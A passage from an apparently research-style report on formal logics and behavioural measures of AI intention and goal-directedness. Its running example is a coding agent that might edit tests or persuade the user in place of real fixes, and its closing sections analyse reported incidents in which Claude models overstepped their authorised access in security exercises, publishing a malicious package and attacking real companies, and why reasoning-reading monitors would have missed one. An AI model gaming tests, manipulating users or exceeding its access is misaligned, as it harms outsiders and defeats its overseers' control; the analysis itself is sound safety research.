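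1. There is a group of variables Y that includes all of O, and each variable in Y has its own set of settings. For the variables in O, these sets include e.
2. Take the expected total utility of following π. Some alternative policy has at least as high an expected total utility when each variable in Y keeps, in its own set of settings, the value it would have had under π.
3. No smaller choice of Y or of the settings satisfies the second condition.

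The alternative policy has to come from a reference set that the modeller selects. The third condition keeps irrelevant variables out of Y.

Suppose the coding agent values only correctness, so its utility is 1 if the program is correct and 0 otherwise. The example involves no chance, so there is only one setting. The agent repairs the function and gets a utility of 1. The table shows the utility it would get by waiting if certain variables kept the values that the repair gives them.

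| Variables that keep their values | Utility of waiting | As good as repairing? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no |
| *correct* | 1 | yes |
| *slow* | 0 | no |
| *correct* and *slow* | 1 | yes, but *correct* is enough by itself |

The agent intends *correct* and does not intend *slow*. This holds even if it dislikes slowness by, say, 0.2. Repairing is then worth 0.8, which is less than waiting if the program will be correct anyway (1) but more than waiting if it will be slow anyway (−0.2). The definition therefore also works for an agent that has weighed and accepted a side effect, such as the patient who dreads the drill.

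It also distinguishes means from side effects. Ward and colleagues prove that every intended outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. Buying alcohol lies on the path from Carol's decision to her getting drunk, whereas her hangover is on a side branch. If she minds the hangover, it also affects her utility. But she still doesn't intend it, because a hangover guaranteed even if she stayed sober would not make staying sober more attractive.

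The definition needs a possibility that the test-suite model lacks, in which the agent waits and the program is correct but not slow. Earlier attempts to separate the two atoms also needed extra possibilities, which the modeller had to pick by hand. A causal model generates them by the general rule of changing one variable and leaving the other mechanisms alone. But the modeller still chooses the variables and the reference set. For example, if an agent values only passing tests and the reference set contains only *edit*, the agent intends nothing by repairing, since editing was already as good.

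### Testing learned systems

An observer seldom knows an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. In this version, the second condition is that the agent changes its policy when the variables in Y are certain to keep their values. They prove that the two versions are equivalent if the agent maximises expected utility under every intervention and chooses a policy over the alternative only when that policy is strictly better.

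To apply this to the test-suite model, suppose the user has locked the tests, so the agent can only repair or wait. One agent values *correct*, another *pass* and a third *slow*. Each waits if repairing would gain it nothing.

| What the user arranges | Values *correct* | Values *pass* | Values *slow* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | repairs | repairs | repairs |
| The program will be correct whatever the agent does | waits | waits | repairs |
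| The tests will accept any program | repairs | waits | repairs |
| The server will make any program slow | repairs | repairs | waits |

The three agents behave identically in the first row, but each has a different pattern of behaviour over the whole table. The agent that values *pass* waits in the second row because a correct program passes the tests, so it also intends *correct* as a means to *pass*.

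Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent was trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of this agent, it carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself enough of a reason for the agent to go there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin was in front of it. By the behavioural definition, only the second agent intended to get the coin.

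Ward and colleagues also test GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. The model initially told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended chewing an aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. In another test, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user said the word, but not when the user said "apple".

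In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. By the behavioural definition, it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or the mention may have changed how it balanced helpfulness against harm. Either way, the added sentence gave the model new information, which is a general problem with tests that guarantee an outcome by announcing it. A coding agent is easier to test because the user can install a correct function without comment and see what the agent does.

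The behavioural definition also applies very widely. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so it counts as intending warmth. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers many systems, and say it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

### The intention quotient

After an accident, nobody can rerun events with the outcome guaranteed. Cano Córdoba and colleagues instead compare what an agent did with what it could have done. They model its situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. For a given event, let P(s) be the probability that the agent's policy leads to it from state s. Let Pmax(s) and Pmin(s) be the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could give it. They define two measures:

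- scope of agency: σ(s) = Pmax(s) − Pmin(s)
- intention quotient: ρ(s) = (P(s) − Pmin(s)) / σ(s)

The values for a sequence of states are the average of σ and the average of ρ weighted by σ. Moments when the agent could make little difference therefore have little effect on the average of ρ.

The intention quotient improves on Broersen's definition of an attempt. Under that definition, an agent that repairs the code isn't trying to make the tests pass if repairs work 70 per cent of the time and editing the tests is certain to work. The agent's intention quotient for *pass* is 0.7, and it would be 0.99 if repairs worked 99 per cent of the time.

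In the main experiment, a simulated car hits a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. Cano Córdoba and colleagues require a scope of agency of at least 0.5 before they draw any conclusion. If that is met, a quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence of intention, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. In the original scenario, the quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18 because the car could do little to change the result. They therefore generated similar collisions, varying the slipperiness of the road, the caution of the pedestrian and the presence of the truck. Over 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope of agency reached the threshold. They concluded that there was evidence the car intended to hit the pedestrian. Of two other driving policies, one ended with a quotient of 0.14, and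 the other was still at about 0.53 after 100 scenarios.

The first car's high quotient could also be due to recklessness, since a car that drives fast to save time may hit pedestrians almost as often as one that aims at them. The quotient doesn't distinguish recklessness from intention, just as it doesn't distinguish *correct* from *slow*. It also doesn't account for what the car believed, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge as an intrinsic limitation. A low quotient is more convincing as evidence against intention. The car with a quotient of 0.14 had many opportunities to make a collision likely and didn't take them. Cano Córdoba's thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), presents the method as a way to help determine responsibility when autonomous systems cause harm.

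### Some goal always fits

These tests start with a particular outcome and check whether the agent was pursuing it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask what an observer can conclude when both the agent's goal and its beliefs are unknown. Their observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs.

The observer attributes to the system a "teleo-environment", which consists of an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of succeeding at least once in that environment.

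They prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, and that behaviour is *uniquely* optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. For a deterministic system, the observer can construct such a teleo-environment by attributing the belief that any departure from the system's actual behaviour would make success permanently impossible. A program that only prints the time then counts as a perfectly rational agent that believes it could never succeed if it printed anything else. Behaving optimally for some goal therefore does not distinguish agents from other systems.

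Requiring such attributions to make sense over time does not exclude them. If an attribution is permissible now, an updated version of it is permissible after the system receives new input. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the agent must also assume that it has not yet succeeded. For example, suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that it has already succeeded, in which case action A would bring a second success. If it has not succeeded, only action B will work. To maximise its chance of succeeding at least once, it should choose B, as if it were sure that it had not yet succeeded.

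*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) contains the formal treatment. McGregor and colleagues regard multiple attributions as a strength, since taking the intentional stance is a choice, but they admit that their framework offers no way to say which attribution is better. They suspect that limits on an agent's memory and reasoning will provide one, since the result about updating can fail for agents with limited memory. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), which Virgo wrote with Martin Biehl, is more demanding because it also considers the system's internal states. For a given decision problem, these states must change as an agent's beliefs should, and the system must act optimally on those beliefs.

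### Measuring goal-directedness

Attributions can also be compared by how well they predict. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use this idea to define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). To measure how far a system's behaviour is directed at a given utility function, they proceed as follows:

1. For each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions, from a hopeless agent to a perfect one.
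2. Choose the policy in this range that best predicts what the system does.
3. Subtract the predictive accuracy of a uniformly random guess.

They measure accuracy by the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to each choice. For a single decision among n actions,

MEG = max E[log q(d) − log(1/n)]

where d is the system's choice, q(d) is the probability that the predicting policy gives it, and the maximum is over the policies from the first step.

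In their example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, with an average log probability of −0.50. A random guess has −0.69, and the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

The measure can rank the three goal sets that remained after the count. Suppose the coding agent always repairs when all three actions are available, and let utility be 1 inside the goal set and 0 outside.

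| Goal set | Best prediction | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| {s1} | always *repair* | 1.10 |
| {s1, s2} | *repair* or *edit*, equally often | 0.41 |
| {s1, s2, s3} | each action equally often | 0 |

The goal set {s1} scores highest because it predicts the repair with certainty. But this ranking depends on assuming that an indifferent agent chooses at random. An agent that works down a list and repairs first would have the same scores, even if it cared only about passing tests. The measure also doesn't distinguish seeking outcomes from avoiding them, so {s2, s3} scores 1.10 as well, because the agent always avoids both. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the sign for agents that do worse than chance.

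They found a similar preference for narrow goals in an experiment with a simulated agent on a grid. As they enlarged the target area from one square to four along each edge, the optimal agent's score for the true goal fell. The best score across all the utility functions they considered stayed higher, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares. A goal of reaching only those squares therefore predicted its behaviour better than the true goal did.

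MEG is zero for anything the agent can't affect. A deterministic agent gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs, which is the same trivial attribution that McGregor and colleagues found. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by leaving the agent's own actions out of the utility function. For the same reason, they advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

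A low MEG can mean that an agent lacks the goal or that it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They give a model a goal and ask how much of its ability it uses:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

A coding agent scores 0.5 if it writes correct programs 60 per cent of the time, could do so 90 per cent of the time, and would do so 30 per cent of the time if it behaved randomly.

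Everitt and colleagues estimate a model's full ability by testing each part of a task separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and can measure the blocks as often as it likes with an inaccurate ruler. They test how accurately the model measures when measuring is the whole task, then use that accuracy to simulate how tall a tower it could build. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 fell short of their estimated ability, often because they took too few measurements. But combining several steps may be a separate skill, in which case part of the shortfall reflects a lack of ability.

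### Is it all in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no behavioural measure of goal-directedness is objective. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and different models can fit the same system equally well.

Much of their case concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Any goal can be made more specific by adding another condition, and they see no general way to tell which version the mouse has. Similarly, a coding agent that intends to write a correct program may intend this only in the current project, or only if the user will check.

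They also describe cases in which the measures don't work. If there is no cheese on the grid, a mouse looking for cheese behaves the same as one that isn't. If two mice compete for the cheese, what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become intractable.

Some researchers do not expect to find goals by looking inside a system, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the information is missing from the weights, since an observer could probably identify the task by testing each network on examples of both.

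The argument about fit is harder to answer, but it proves less than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. The fit between a bridge and an engineer's model of it is also a relation. The engineer chooses what to include in the model, but not whether the bridge holds the load the model predicts. Similarly, an observer chooses to describe the coding agent in terms of *correct*, *pass* and *slow*, but whether the agent still repairs when the program will be correct anyway is a fact about the agent.

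The same reply works for many of the finer descriptions. Someone who wonders whether the mouse wants cheese or just food can offer it bread. If two descriptions imply the same behaviour in every situation, an observer doesn't need to choose between them to predict the mouse. The goal is out of reach in the grid without cheese, as with the locked function in the test-suite model. MEG is zero in that grid, which MacDermott and colleagues interpret as a lack of evidence about the goal, not as evidence that the mouse has no goal.

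The beliefs that an observer can reasonably attribute to an agent are also limited. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take several steps, its policy contains an accurate model of its environment, which an observer can extract. Such an agent acts on accurate information about the results of its actions, so it would be hard to defend attributing to it the belief that any change in its behaviour would be fatal. McGregor and Chrisley, in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (2020), argue more generally that thinking in terms of beliefs and goals is useful for reasons that go beyond human psychology.

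But this result does not identify the agent's goals, because the observer gives the agent goals and extracts the model from how it pursues them. Such results also leave open whether the agent represents the model internally, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes of a related theorem, which assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function. The result guarantees nothing about agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, so it does not help with the agent in the test-suite model, which acts only once.

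Rajcic and Søgaard would rather run realistic simulations and watch how agents behave than attribute goals to them, though they accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them. But a user who has watched an agent in a hundred simulated projects still has to predict what it will do in a real one, which requires an assumption about what stays the same, and a stable goal is a natural candidate.

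### What evidence would decide

The dispute is partly empirical. An observer could attribute a goal to an agent from its behaviour in some situations, then predict its behaviour in new situations where rival goals would lead to different actions. The observer should compare these predictions with those of a statistical model that does not use goals. If one attribution consistently predicts best, including under interventions like those in the table of three agents, it is more than a convenient description. If attributions that fit the original situations equally well predict the new ones no better than the statistical model, Rajcic and Søgaard are right about that agent. The new situations need to resemble the ones that matter, because behavioural data alone can only place bounds on what an agent will do in an unfamiliar environment, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits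 of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

A system's internal activity can also provide evidence about its goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through a grid towards a target. They trained a probe, a small network that reads a larger one's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests the model was often pursuing the target with a poor map, although some mistakes would be optimal on a wrong map by chance.

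When Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key on the grid, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key, so the goal in its instructions did not fully explain its behaviour. They also tried to change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. This worked only when they altered every layer of the network at once, so they have not shown that the maps they reconstructed guide its choices. A successful intervention of this kind would be strong evidence. For a coding agent, researchers might alter only its internal record of whether the program is correct and find that it stops making repairs, while altering its record of the program's speed makes no difference.

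Even if an agent's behaviour reveals a goal, it may not show whose goal it is. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) conjectures that private instructions could have led an agent to post anything it posts online by itself. An exception is a response that comes too quickly for a person to have written the instructions. Similarly, a user who sees a coding agent edit the tests may be unable to tell whether it chose to or was told to without seeing its instructions.

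## What the logics offer for learned agents

If a programmer has stored an agent's goals as data, nobody has to infer them, and a logic of goals can be used to prove what the agent will do. A trained network has no such store and, as Cano Córdoba notes, plans only implicitly, so anyone who wants to state its goals must first choose a language for them.

### Goals as stored data

The programming language GOAL, which de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues present in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, gives each agent a belief base and a goal base. Both are sets of ordinary sentences. Earlier agent languages stored goals as plans, or things to do, while GOAL stores the outcomes the agent is meant to bring about. Bel p is true if p follows from the belief base, and Goal p is true if p is in the goal base. The goal base must meet three conditions:

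1. No goal follows from what the agent already believes.
2. Each goal is consistent by itself.
3. If p is a goal and q follows from p by logic alone, q is a goal too, unless the agent already believes it.

These conditions separate *correct* from *slow*. Suppose the programmer gives the coding agent the goal *correct*, and the agent believes that any correct program will be slow. Goal *slow* is still false, because *slow* does not follow from *correct* by logic alone. The programmer wrote down *correct* and left out *slow*, so no theory of decision problems is needed to tell which one is the goal.

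Goals don't agglomerate in GOAL. An agent can have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the cinema without having the goal of being in both places at once.

A GOAL program also links actions to purposes. It consists of rules of the form "if this condition on beliefs and goals is true, do that action". De Boer and colleagues explain that the goal in the condition indicates what the action is good for. A rule that begins "if *correct* is a goal" therefore shows why the agent repaired the function, which KARO's agenda could not show.

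### Proving what a designed agent will do

By default, a GOAL agent is blindly committed, so it keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved it. A programmer can override this with a special action, drop(p), which removes every goal that entails p. Suppose a user wants *pass* ∧ *correct*, and the coding agent has three rules:

1. If *correct* is a goal, repair the function.
2. If *pass* is a goal and *correct* is not, edit the tests.
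3. If *correct* is a goal and the agent believes the function is locked, drop *correct*.

The second and third rules are dangerous together, although the second might be meant for users who ask only for passing tests and the third looks like a sensible way to avoid futile effort. When the agent finds the function locked, it drops *correct*, and it also drops *pass* ∧ *correct* because that goal entails *correct*. *Pass* stays in the goal base, so the agent then edits the tests.

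A programmer can find this fault without running the program. The programming logic describes actions with Hoare triples. The triple {p} a {q} means that if p is true before the agent tries to do a, then q is true afterwards. (If a is unavailable, nothing changes.) To prove that the agent keeps the goal *correct* until it believes the program is correct, it is enough to prove one triple for each rule:

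{Goal *correct* ∧ ¬Bel *correct*} rule {Goal *correct* ∨ Bel *correct*}

The first two rules pass this check. The third fails because, after dropping the goal, the agent neither has it nor believes it has achieved it. De Boer and colleagues prove that such a property requires exactly this kind of check. Checking rules is much less work than checking possible runs of the program, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the program's size.

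Proving that something will *eventually* happen also requires a rule that brings it about and a fair program, meaning one in which no action stays available forever without the agent trying it. De Boer and colleagues use proofs of this kind to verify a shopping agent whose goal is to buy Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* and Bratman's 1987 book. They prove that the agent will come to *believe* that it has bought both. Whether it has actually bought them depends on whether the programmer described the effects of its actions accurately.

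*GOAL Agents Instantiate Intention Logic* (Hindriks and van der Hoek, 2008) shows how to translate GOAL's logic into Cohen and Levesque's, so part of Cohen and Levesque's theory applies to real programs. One difference is that Cohen and Levesque's agents give up a goal they believe impossible, while a GOAL agent does so only if its programmer includes a rule for it. Hindriks's *A verification logic for goal agents* adds results on fully representing GOAL agents in a logic.

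Designers can also attach an explicit record of attitudes to a language model. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) define a data format that records which desire an intention fulfils, what justifies it and when the agent held it. They test whether language models given this format can describe mental states coherently. But such a record is evidence about the model's goals only if the model's actions depend on it. In GOAL, an agent's actions must depend on its goal base because the rules refer to it.

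### Choosing a language for a network's goals

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) distinguishes the form of a goal from its meaning. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" have different forms but roughly the same meaning, since they favour much the same behaviour. The form still matters for planning, because it is easier to start from one dish to cook than from many restaurants to avoid.

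Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it, and the agent's goal is usually given as a reward function that assigns a number to each experience. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho hold that rewards get their meaning from how they rank policies, or ways of behaving, so two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank all policies alike.

A small change in a goal's form can change its meaning. In their example, a runner aims to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, adds the goal of beating the previous day's time. If there is no penalty for slower days, the runner can collect the most improvements by repeatedly speeding up and slowing down. Similarly, a coding agent rewarded for each newly passing test could do best by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same function. An equal penalty for each newly failing test would remove that incentive.

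Some goals cannot be expressed as a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience. Abel and Ho report a theorem that, for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one.

For example, suppose a coding agent writes two files and can indent each with tabs or spaces. The user accepts either style as long as both files use the same one. When the agent reaches the second file, its state does not include which style it used in the first. Let the rewards be *a* for tabs and *b* for spaces in the first file, and *c* for tabs and *d* for spaces in the second.

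| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| tabs, tabs | *a* + *c* | yes |
| spaces, spaces | *b* + *d* | yes |
| tabs, spaces | *a* + *d* | no |
| spaces, tabs | *b* + *c* | no |

The two acceptable policies have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so no choice of the four numbers makes both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. The problem disappears if the state records the first choice. It also cannot arise when the agent makes only one decision, as in the test-suite model, because a reward of 1 for acceptable outcomes and 0 for the rest then expresses any set. Abel and Ho's informal statement that every finite environment has an inexpressible set is therefore too strong.

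An observer who considers only Markov rewards could watch this agent indent consistently in a thousand projects and never find the goal that explains this behavior. Ordinary propositional logic can express that goal as "tabs in both files or spaces in both".

Stating goals in a language also lets an observer combine them. Abel and Ho describe a rat that takes one route when it wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and another when it wants the big cheese and a small pink one. To predict what the rat will do when it wants all three, an observer has to combine the goals first and then work out the route. Averaging the two routes might give a path that goes straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones.

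### Goals in temporal logic

Temporal logic is among the goal languages that Abel and Ho list as more expressive than Markov reward. *General agents contain world models* uses a small part of it. A basic goal is to be in one of a set of target states now, at the next step or eventually. A tester can arrange basic goals in a sequence or join sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence.

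The theorem concerns an agent that accepts any such goal up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. A tester who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

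If a repair works 70 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this limit is about 0.22 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. An agent that handles longer sequences must therefore have a more accurate model of what its actions do.

The proof uses either-or goals whose two halves can't both come true. For example, a tester could ask a coding agent to make either more than seven of its next ten repairs work or seven or fewer, with a different first action for each half. The agent's first action shows which half it has the better chance of achieving. Repeating the test with other numbers in place of seven narrows down the probability that a repair works.

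This complements goal inference, which needs a model of the world to infer a goal from behaviour. A tester could give an agent known goals to find out what it believes its actions do, then use those beliefs to interpret its behaviour when its goal is unknown. That would supply the beliefs that most logics of intention take as given, provided the agent relies on the same information in both cases.

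The assumptions are demanding. The environment must have finitely many states, fixed probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The agent must see the whole state and never choose at random. A coding agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't return to the earlier state, it doesn't see what the user is thinking, and if it is a language model, its choices are usually partly random. In experiments, the method recovered accurate models from agents that fell well short of the required success rate, but this doesn't show that it would work without the other assumptions.

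### Trying to do what someone wants

Users care how an agent's goals relate to their own. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He describes the definition as imprecise and gives no formula for it. The translation into logic below is this report's own.

Let I be the AI's intention operator, and let ⟨D⟩p mean that p is true at some state compatible with what H wants. With the binder ↓, which names the state the evaluation has reached, there are two natural translations:

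- **Wants now:** ↓y.I↓x.@y⟨D⟩x
- **Wants then:** I↓x.⟨D⟩x

To evaluate the first, call the present state y. Go to each outcome in the AI's goal set, call it x, then return to y and check that x is compatible with what H wants there. The formula is true if every intended outcome fits what H wants *now*. The second formula leaves out the return to y. It is true if every intended outcome fits what H *would* want once it had come about. (The binder's computational cost is no obstacle in a finite model where every state has a name.)

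The two formulas differ if the AI can change what H wants. Suppose the coding agent has another action, *persuade*, in which it edits the tests and convinces the user that passing tests are all that matters. This action leads to a new state, s5, with the same atoms as s2. The user is content with s1, s2 or s5 at s5, but wants only s1, the correct program, at every other state.

| Agent's goal set | Fits what the user wants now | Fits what the user would want then |
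|---|---|---|
| {s1} | true | true |
| {s2} | false | false |
| {s5} | false | true |
| {s1, s5} | false | true |

The agent in the third row intends to tamper with the tests and to leave the user happy about it. If a company judges its agents by asking users afterwards whether they got what they wanted, it is checking something close to the second formula, and the answers would not distinguish this agent from the one that repairs the function.

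The first formula is safer here but too strict in other cases. Suppose a user wants the tests to pass but does not know that they check for the wrong result. An agent intends to explain this, and the user will then want different tests. The intended outcome does not fit what the user wants now, so the first formula is false and the second is true, as in the persuasion case. Both formulas depend only on what H wants at each state, not on how those wants change, so neither can distinguish informing someone from manipulating them.

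Both formulas also concern what H really wants, but Christiano's definition allows for honest mistakes. An AI that buys apples because it wrongly thinks H prefers them to oranges still counts as aligned. Putting Bel in front of the first formula allows for such mistakes. The resulting formula is true if, at every state the AI thinks it might be in, its intended outcomes fit what H wants at that state.

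### Three models on the open internet

A real case tests how far these operators help. In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. Each model had to retrieve a secret, the "flag", from a target machine. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic analysed three of the incidents in depth.

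| Model | What it aimed at | What it had evidence for | What it disregarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository | the flag | The internet it had reached was real. | nearly all of that evidence |
| An internal research model, which broke into outside companies' systems | the flag | The internet it had reached was real. | much of that evidence, until it recognised a real company's name |
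| Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target | the flag | The company was real, as the model recognised. | whether anyone had authorised the attack |

Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. It is therefore reasonable to attribute I *flag* in all three cases, and nothing suggests I *harm*, where *harm* means harm to outsiders. Anthropic also reran part of the Mythos 5 incident with an added line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet. The model never published the package by its original route in these reruns, but in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

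But not intending harm (¬I *harm*) is weaker than intending to avoid it (I ¬*harm*). The goal set of an agent that cares only about the flag includes both harmful and harmless outcomes. The people running the exercise wanted the flag without harm to outsiders, so the "wants now" formula is false for such an agent. Although it pursued only the task it was given, it was not trying to do what they wanted.

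The verdict changes if the model was sure that everything around it was simulated. The formula with Bel in front could then be true, and the model would be like the assistant who buys the wrong fruit. Anthropic gave roughly this explanation in July, because the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation. It withdrew the explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

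Two results count against the July explanation for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident, without the context, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as signs of a real system, whereas the original run had clearly done so for about 1 per cent. Anthropic also reran a decision point with stronger clues that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent.

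An agent that intends to avoid harm, and acts on its beliefs, should go ahead less often when harm seems more likely. So either Mythos 5 did not intend to avoid harm, its written statements did not report the beliefs it acted on, or it avoided only harm it was certain of. The third explanation fits its response to the unambiguous line, but it is easy to miss in a logic where belief is all or nothing. These results come from edited reruns graded largely by AI, so they can't settle the question alone.

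### Is recklessness expressible?

Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The legal concept is stricter. According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), British law now requires the accused to have been aware of the risk, while an outside standard determines whether the risk was unreasonable. Negligence requires only that the person should have been aware of the risk.

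The operators can express part of this:

does(a) ∧ ¬Bel ¬⟨a⟩*harm* ∧ ¬I *harm*

An agent that satisfies this formula is about to do a, does not rule out that a will lead to harm, and does not intend the harm. Every careful driver also satisfies it, and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) uses driving as an example of a risk to others that people consider reasonable. Logan's probability operator could add a threshold, such as Pr(⟨a⟩*harm*) ≥ 0.1, but someone still has to choose the number. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* leaves open what standard should apply to an artificial agent.

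Logics with duties come closer. *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen 2009) combines stit operators with knowledge and obligation, and treats several legal kinds of guilty mind as violations of different obligations. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* defines a kind of responsibility that requires the agent to have knowingly seen to a result that it could knowingly have prevented. A reckless agent does not know that harm will follow, so it is not responsible for the harm in this sense. It can still be responsible for the risk, if it knowingly created one that it could have avoided. The modeller would then have to add a sentence for "there is an unreasonable risk of harm" to the logic and decide whether it is true.

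Even the awareness condition can hold at one time and not at another. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, up to about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published, almost none did. If these answers reflect its beliefs, the formula was true when the model adopted the plan and false when it carried it out. Evaluating the formula only at the moment of publication would therefore miss the recklessness.

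Another possibility is wilful blindness. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a formal account of what companies know, describes this as deliberately avoiding a process that would reveal the truth. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. But Anthropic found no evidence in the model's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of being misleading, and calls the model's assessment of the situation negligent. Negligence seems the better description of the later stages. The research model ran tests but misread them, labelling 31 per cent of the evidence as real where a separate copy of it labelled 66 per cent. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but almost never questioned whether the attack was authorised. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked much less often.

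None of the logics captures the biased reasoning behind these mistakes. Lorini's comes closest, because it separates what an agent's information rules out from what the agent finds most plausible. The formula ¬K ¬*real* ∧ Bel ¬*real* describes an agent that can't rule out that the internet is real but believes it is simulated. The formula also fits an agent with excellent reasons for that belief. To represent bias, the logic would need a rule for how evidence *ought* to change the agent's ranking of what is plausible. Anthropic's comparison with separate copies of the model is a practical substitute for such a rule.

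### What the formulas add

The formulas make omissions harder to overlook. To formalise "It was only trying to complete its task", which sounds like a defence, someone has to write down the goal set and check whether it includes harmful outcomes. Similarly, "It was trying to do what the user wanted" is incomplete without specifying when the user wanted it. But the formulas add no evidence about any of these models, and a careful writer could express every distinction drawn here in English. Anthropic reached its main findings without a logic of intention.

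A program can also check a formula against the records, which matters when they are long. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would not have caught Mythos 5, because its written claims about a simulation led them to classify its actions as harming nobody real. A rule about actions alone, such as G ¬(*connected* ∧ ¬*listed*), does not have this weakness. This rule means that from now on the agent never connects to a system that is not on an approved list, and nothing the model writes about simulations can change whether its connections satisfy it. But somebody has to supply the list, and none of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope.
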